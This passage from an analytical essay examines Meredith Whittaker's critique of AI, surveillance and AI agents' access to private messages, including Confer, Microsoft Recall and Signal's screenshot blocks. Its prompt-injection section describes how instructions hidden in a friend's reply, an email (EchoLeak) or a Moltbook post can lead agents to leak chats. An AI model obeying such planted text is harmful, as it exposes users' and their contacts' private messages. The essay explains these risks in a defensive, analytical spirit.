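Whittaker rejected this answer in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, a paper she wrote with David Gray Widder and Sarah Myers West that Nature published in 2024. She returned to it in an interview with the AI Now Institute, published ahead of the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026. She said open-source software did spread power because programmers could reuse and change it. AI benefits from open source's reputation, but someone who downloads a model still lacks the data, labour and computing power needed to build the next one. They also lack a way to reach customers,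 whereas Google can add the same model to products that billions of people already use.

Whittaker granted that open models are useful. A factory can run one on its own machines and keep its data away from a cloud provider, and a researcher can examine how a model works. Signal's face-blurring model is open source.

Whittaker's reasoning about who can build large models is sound, but her argument is less informative about who can use them without being watched, which is a large part of the privacy problem. She told AI Now that large language models are too big to run on a phone, which is true of the most capable ones. But smaller language models run on recent phones and can summarise a message without sending it anywhere.

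### Does AI need the surveillance business?

The claim that AI "requires" the surveillance business model conflates two very different kinds of data, the records of behaviour that advertising companies keep and the public text that chatbots mostly learn from.

In Al Jazeera English's *AI and Surveillance Capitalism* (2024), Whittaker lists four sources of training text: 4chan, Reddit, YouTube comments and Wikipedia. Advertising pays for the first three, so the business she criticises helped produce their text, but Wikipedia runs on donations. A developer can also train a model on a Reddit comment without knowing who wrote it or what that person later bought.

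Her Hamburg speech also contradicts the stronger claim. In it she proposed smaller models trained on data that people create for the purpose, which would not require surveillance. The history she gives supports a narrower claim, that advertising built the companies best placed to profit from large models.

Whittaker argued that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers that did not begin in advertising, could not operate alone. OpenAI started as a nonprofit laboratory, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Whittaker told the AI Now Institute in an earlier conversation that OpenAI needed Microsoft's cloud. In Hamburg she called OpenAI, Mistral and Inflection "barnacles on the hull of the Big Tech ship" and Anthropic "a kind of subsidiary of Google and Amazon".

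Inflection's case supports her claim, since Microsoft had hired its leaders and most of its staff two months before. According to Tech Policy Press, Microsoft and Amazon profit both from their investments in AI companies and from the computing those companies buy. Moonshot, a Beijing company founded in 2023 that publishes the weights of its Kimi models, has a similar backer in Alibaba, which runs one of China's largest clouds. Anthropic looks less like a subsidiary now that it has its own stock market listing and decides for itself when to delay training.

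A company that rents servers depends on a few suppliers, but it doesn't necessarily share their business model or handle personal data as they do. In San Diego, Whittaker counted any technology company as part of the surveillance economy if it sells services or infrastructure to companies that make their money from advertising. That definition includes nearly every cloud provider. Like AI companies, Signal rents servers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, yet nobody concludes that Signal is in the surveillance business. The comparison has limits, because Signal needs far less computing power than they do and its suppliers don't own shares in it.

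Her forecast at the Axios summit is a better test because it concerns how AI companies would make money. OpenAI and Anthropic have earned most of their revenue from subscriptions and from charging businesses for access. But in early 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, matched to the conversation's subject, while Anthropic promised to keep ads out of its chatbot, Claude. So the pressure she described is real, but a company can resist it at least for a while.

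### Marlinspike's private chatbot

Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal, now runs Confer, a chatbot he built so that only the user can read the chats. Constantin (2026), in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*, reports that Marlinspike himself cannot read them.

This is harder to do for a chatbot than for a messenger. Signal's servers can pass on a message without decrypting it, but a language model needs the decrypted question to produce an answer. Confer's published design therefore decrypts the question inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the server that the hardware seals off from the server's owner. Before sending a question, the user's device requests a signed report identifying the software that runs there and checks it against the published version. The device then encrypts the question with a key that only the sealed part can use.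 The answer comes back encrypted, and the user keeps the keys to saved chats.

Whittaker has criticised a similar arrangement at WhatsApp. She told the AI Now Institute that WhatsApp sends data away for AI processing and still calls this end-to-end encrypted by "counting their server as an end", which she called "messy and dishonest". Much of her objection applies to Confer, because both services rely on sealed hardware. Signal users have to trust the mathematics and their own phones. Confer users must also trust the maker of the server's chips, so their guarantee is weaker, though still far stronger than a company's promise not to look at their data.

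Confer is a good counterexample to the idea that a chatbot must collect data about its users. It isn't evidence against the concentration of power, because it runs open models that other companies paid to train, on expensive chips in data centres. But it does show that open models let a small company offer a private service without first building a model, a use Whittaker gives little weight to in her criticism.

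Marlinspike says the big AI companies could also offer private chats, but do not. He likened an ordinary chatbot conversation to "a huge group chat", since the company stores it for training and analysis. One reason unrelated to advertising is that companies want to catch misuse. He says they score everything users do and send the worst cases to human reviewers. He would rather they monitor the models, using small AI systems that each look for one kind of bad behaviour. That might catch a model that deceives its user but miss one that obediently helps someone plan a crime.

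## 2025 onward: AI agents and the security of private messages

In February 2025 Whittaker spoke on a panel at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Much of what she said repeated her argument about concentrated power, but The Irish Times' *Rapid growth of AI poses ‘profound’ threat to privacy* also reports her saying that owners who wanted returns on billions of dollars were cutting corners. Her main example was Microsoft's Recall, which takes a screenshot every few seconds and stores the text in it. Until then she had mostly talked about companies gathering data on their own servers, whereas Recall gathers it on the user's computer.

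### Booking a concert

A month later, on 7 March, at the SXSW festival in Austin, she described someone asking an AI agent to book a concert and tell their friends, an example she has used with small changes ever since. According to TechRadar's *Agentic AI has “profound” issues with security and privacy, Signal President says*, the agent would need the browser, the payment card, the calendar and the messaging app. Whittaker said this would take "something that looks like root permission", meaning the right to do anything on a computer, including opening any app's data. She added that the data was "almost certainly" going to a cloud server for processing.

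Whittaker was using "root" loosely. In July, at a UN conference in Geneva, she told the same restaurant story and said that not all agents technically have root access, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* (2025). Her point was that one program can access many apps at once.

How much access an agent needs depends on its design. An agent could find the tickets, ask the user to approve the payment, and write a message for the user to paste into Signal, all without seeing a chat. But the user would still have to do part of the work, and companies are selling agents on the promise that users won't have to. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicted that Copilot would do people's Christmas shopping by following family group chats to learn who wanted what. Constantin reports that Whittaker, in her June 2026 Bloomberg interview, went through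 the access this would take, from her home address to "the ability to message my siblings on my behalf", and called it "a kind of a backdoor".

A backdoor is usually a way in that the owner doesn't know about, but here the owner has agreed to it. The word fits the siblings' position better, since nobody asked for their consent.

The example was partly hypothetical in 2025. By November 2026, Google's Gemini could order food and book rides through other companies' Android apps (Keverenge, 2026, *Signal is blocking screenshots*).

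### What encryption leaves open

Signal must decrypt a message to show it to the user. Any software that can see the screen, including an AI agent, can then read the message without breaking Signal's encryption.

The operating system normally runs each app in its own compartment, so Signal and the calendar, for example, cannot access each other's data. Whittaker calls the boundary between the operating system and the apps a "blood-brain barrier", after the layer of cells that keeps most harmful substances in the blood out of the brain. An agent built into the operating system has permission to cross that boundary.

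The metaphor makes the boundary sound stronger than it was. Apple, Google and Microsoft could always have read what apps display, and Signal's users relied on them not to. But reading the screen is now a selling point, and text that used to disappear when someone closed a chat may end up in a database or on a server that Signal does not control.

AI also makes a stolen archive easier to use. At SXSW, according to Above the Law's *SXSW Privacy Discussion*, Whittaker asked the audience to imagine a database of every message they had ever sent, with a link to it shared with everyone they knew and a bot that could summarise it all. With a bot like that, a thief who has ten years of someone's messages can ask for the victim's prescriptions, or for the time the victim talked to a journalist, without reading through the whole archive.

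### Prompt injection

Broad access is more dangerous because agents can follow instructions from people other than their users. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in something the agent reads, so that the agent follows them instead of the user's. This works because the user's request, a web page and a friend's reply all reach a language model as text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from information.

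In Geneva, Whittaker explained the risk using the example of an agent arranging a restaurant meal. The agent asks the user's friends when they are free, and a normal reply would be that 9 p.m. works. Instead, a hacker gets the agent to read a different message with instructions added. If the agent can read chats and send messages, it could follow those instructions and send the chats to the hacker.

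Researchers have already demonstrated this on real products. In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the attacker only had to send an email. Copilot would find it while searching for an answer and follow the instructions inside, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft has fixed that flaw, but Eric Rescorla, a security engineer who writes as ekr (2026), says in a working draft on AI security policy that nobody knows how to completely secure agents that take input from third parties.

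People fall for tricks too, but a trick that works on one agent may work on every copy of it. OpenClaw is an agent that people install on their own machines and often give their passwords to. Many OpenClaw agents posted on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and Fortune (2026) reported that instructions planted in one post could reach potentially millions of agents. The standard defence is isolation, which Krebs on Security (2026) describes as controlling exactly who and what can talk to the agent. An agent that books a concert is hard to isolate because it has to read strangers' websites and friends' replies.

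### "Existential threat"

In November 2025, at the Slush technology conference in Helsinki, Whittaker told Nolan that an agent's access to Signal messages and contacts "is an attack vector" that "really nullifies our reason for being". She called agents an "existential threat" to secure messaging and to anyone who builds apps for phones or computers. Here she was referring to the survival of apps like Signal, whereas in 2023 she had said that AI's present harms were existential for vulnerable people.

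She said companies were rushing because they had spent so much on data centres that they had to justify their valuations to investors every quarter, and this led to "reckless deployments that bypass security teams". She did not name a company where that had happened. Recall's history fits her account fairly well. Microsoft announced it in May 2024, withdrew it after security researchers objected, and brought back a revised version in 2025. A company that had listened to its security staff would probably have found the problems first. But the withdrawal shows that public criticism can outweigh the pressure to release.

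Whittaker has given different answers about whether better engineering could solve the problem. In Geneva the journalist Kenneth Cukier asked whether she objected to agents as such or to how companies were building them, and she said, "it's an implementation concern". She wanted engineering changes that would let app developers refuse agents access and let outside researchers inspect agents, and she wanted companies to prove mathematically that the critical parts behave as intended. Five months later she argued that part of the problem lies in the idea of an agent.

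### The talk with Tiwari

She made that argument in a talk in Hamburg on 29 December 2025, with Udbhav Tiwari, Signal's vice president of strategy and global affairs. The press covered the talk in January 2026. The full recording is *AI Agent, AI Spy* (2025), from the Chaos Computer Club, the German hackers' association that hosted the talk. Learning Library's *Velvet Glove Coup* has a transcript.

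Whittaker called the change a "velvet glove coup" because control was passing quietly from users and developers to the companies that make operating systems. She said an agent works better the more it knows, and quoted Microsoft marketing that described access to "emails, chats, files, and more" as improving Copilot's "contextual awareness". An agent is also supposed to act without asking. Planning a trip from Paris to Berlin could take hundreds of requests to banks, airlines and calendars, and a system that stopped for permission each time would hardly be an agent. She compared the user's single "yes" to letting plumbers in on the condition that they keep a copy of the keys and can admit anyone they like.

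The conflict is real, but an agent can reduce it by searching freely and stopping for the user's approval only before it pays, sends a message or opens a private chat. On the Berlin trip, it would interrupt the user a few times rather than hundreds of times.

Tiwari then examined Recall, which keeps a database on the computer. One table holds the text of everything Recall has captured, including Signal messages that arrived encrypted. Another table, still empty, was apparently meant to sort the contents into topics such as medical, financial and travel. Tiwari thought this showed an intention to use the data for targeting. But categories would also help people search their own records, so the empty table is weak evidence of that intention.

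Microsoft had by then made Recall opt-in, put it behind a fingerprint or face check, and moved the database into a protected part of the system. Tiwari accepted that this protects a switched-off computer well, but he objected that common malware runs after the owner has logged in, when it can still extract the data "with marginal effort". Such malware could watch new Signal messages as they appear even without Recall, but Recall also exposes past messages, possibly including ones the sender had set to disappear.

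### Compounding errors

The talk also included a calculation that Whittaker called the mathematics of failure. LeVasseur (2026) gives the figures in *AI Agent, AI Spy*. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and a task fails when any step fails, the chance of success is 0.95 to the power of the number of steps, or about 60% for 10 steps and 21% for 30.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one. But coding agents run their programs, see any errors and try again. The 95% success rate per step is also only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. At 99% per step, an agent would finish 30 steps 74% of the time.

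METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures whole tasks instead of steps. It reports how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. This figure was about an hour in March 2025, when Whittaker spoke at SXSW. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

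If 27 hours of work is divided into ten-minute steps, there are 162 steps. An agent that got each step right 95% of the time and never corrected its mistakes would finish about one such task in 4,000. Models finish half of these tasks, which implies a success rate of about 99.6% per step after corrections. The calculation has failed as a forecast that agents would be too unreliable for long tasks.

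Whittaker's point about reliability still partly applies to payments. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with answers that a computer can check, while a wrong booking may not produce an error message. Even if an agent got each step right 99.6% of the time, a 30-step booking would go wrong about 11% of the time. More importantly, these figures describe accidents, whereas an attacker looks for the input that makes the agent fail. A more capable agent may also carry out the attacker's instructions more competently. So progress on METR's tasks addresses Whittaker's point about reliability but not her point about security.

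### Signal's two blocks

Signal first acted against Recall on 21 May 2025, when jlund (2025) announced in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* that Signal's Windows 11 app would block screenshots by default. Microsoft had given developers no simple way to keep an app out of Recall, so Signal marked its window with a flag meant to prevent films from being copied. Windows leaves anything with that flag out of screenshots, and Microsoft's documentation says this covers Recall.

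The block stops Recall from storing what appears in Signal's window on that computer. It does not affect other people's computers in the conversation, and it works only as long as Windows applies the flag. It can also stop screen readers and magnifiers from working properly, so a blind user may have to turn it off to read their messages. Signal made the setting easy to find and warns anyone turning it off. jlund was annoyed that Microsoft had already excluded private browser windows from Recall but not messaging apps.

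The second block came on 20 November 2026, after Apple and Google had built screen-reading assistants into their phones. In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, Whittaker (2026) announced that Signal would restrict these assistants by default. On iPhones with iOS 27, the app now prevents all screenshots. On Android versions where Signal can detect an assistant trying to read the screen, the app turns on its screen protection when it detects one. In *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages*, Pogorelec (2026) took a screenshot inside the app and got only Signal's logo on a white background. This confirms that screenshots fail, but assistants may still be able to read messages in other ways.

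Whittaker herself listed several gaps in Signal's block on AI agents on phones. An agent might read files that are already on the device. Other companies' agents, such as Meta's Muse, ask for accessibility permissions, which exist so that disabled people can use their phones but can also give an agent access to other apps. Apple does not offer the tools for an equivalent block on Macs, so Mac users have to add Signal to a list of apps that Siri may not look at. In *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Klosowski (2026) calls the phone block "a useful new barrier", which seems about right.

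Whittaker wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to let developers opt their apps out of all AI access without breaking the apps' other functions, and to document what their agents do with data. She wrote that Apple and Google were discussing this with Signal. In *AI Agent, AI Spy*, Tiwari and Whittaker had already asked for a stricter rule under which sensitive apps would be off limits by default.

An opt-out would be far better than borrowing a flag from the film industry, but developers could also use it for other reasons. In Geneva, Whittaker observed that Spotify does not want rivals' agents collecting its data about listeners. With an opt-out, Spotify could block agents to protect its business, even if its customers wanted to allow them. Signal avoids this problem by letting users turn its block off, and a general rule could require the same.

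### The companies' replies and the other people in the chat

The companies answer that users are in control. Meta, for example, told reporters that people choose whether to use its AI features, and that the assistant in its messaging apps cannot read messages unless someone sends them to it. If that is true, the assistant is much less intrusive than the agent in Whittaker's example. Meta's assurance does not cover Muse, which works through permissions on the device.

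OpenAI gave a more detailed answer in August 2026, when it released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search, summarise and send texts in Apple's Messages app on a Mac. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reports OpenAI's position that the plugin runs locally by default, does not index or upload the message history, and reads messages only when a request calls for them. If the user stores the ChatGPT conversation in the cloud, any messages in it are stored there too. Installing the plugin also gives ChatGPT access to the whole disk, much more than it needs to read one thread. Keeping a copy of the messages on the Mac doesn't determine who can read them during processing. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, citing Whittaker, points out that agents connected to a cloud provider typically have to be able to read data to work on it.

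Part of Apple's answer is to send harder requests to sealed servers, an approach similar to the one behind Marlinspike's Confer. Whittaker replied in her November post that such systems still let the provider decide how much privacy to guarantee. Her point about the provider's power is fair, but a user who mainly fears hackers may reasonably accept the arrangement.

None of these answers deals with the other people in a conversation. Someone who installs an agent can agree to share their own messages, but a chat also contains other people's. Paul Walsh, a security expert, told Sataua that the people he texts would never find out if he installed the plugin, which he compared to spyware. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout thought that word "a little too strong", because the user has to switch the feature on, but he agreed that the plugin brought significant risk.

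Recipients have always been able to forward a private message or photograph the screen, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation says that AI amplifies this existing problem. But a person has to choose each message they forward, whereas an agent can search years of conversations after a single decision by one user. That user may not have been thinking about the other people in those conversations.

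Large groups make this worse. If one person in ten used such an agent, someone in a group of ten would have a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine did. Blocking every assistant on their own phone would not change that figure. This is a strong reason for Signal to make its block the default, since most people never change the setting, and leaving it on protects their contacts. But anyone can switch it off, and *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026) warns that an assistant on a contact's device can then read both sides of the chat.
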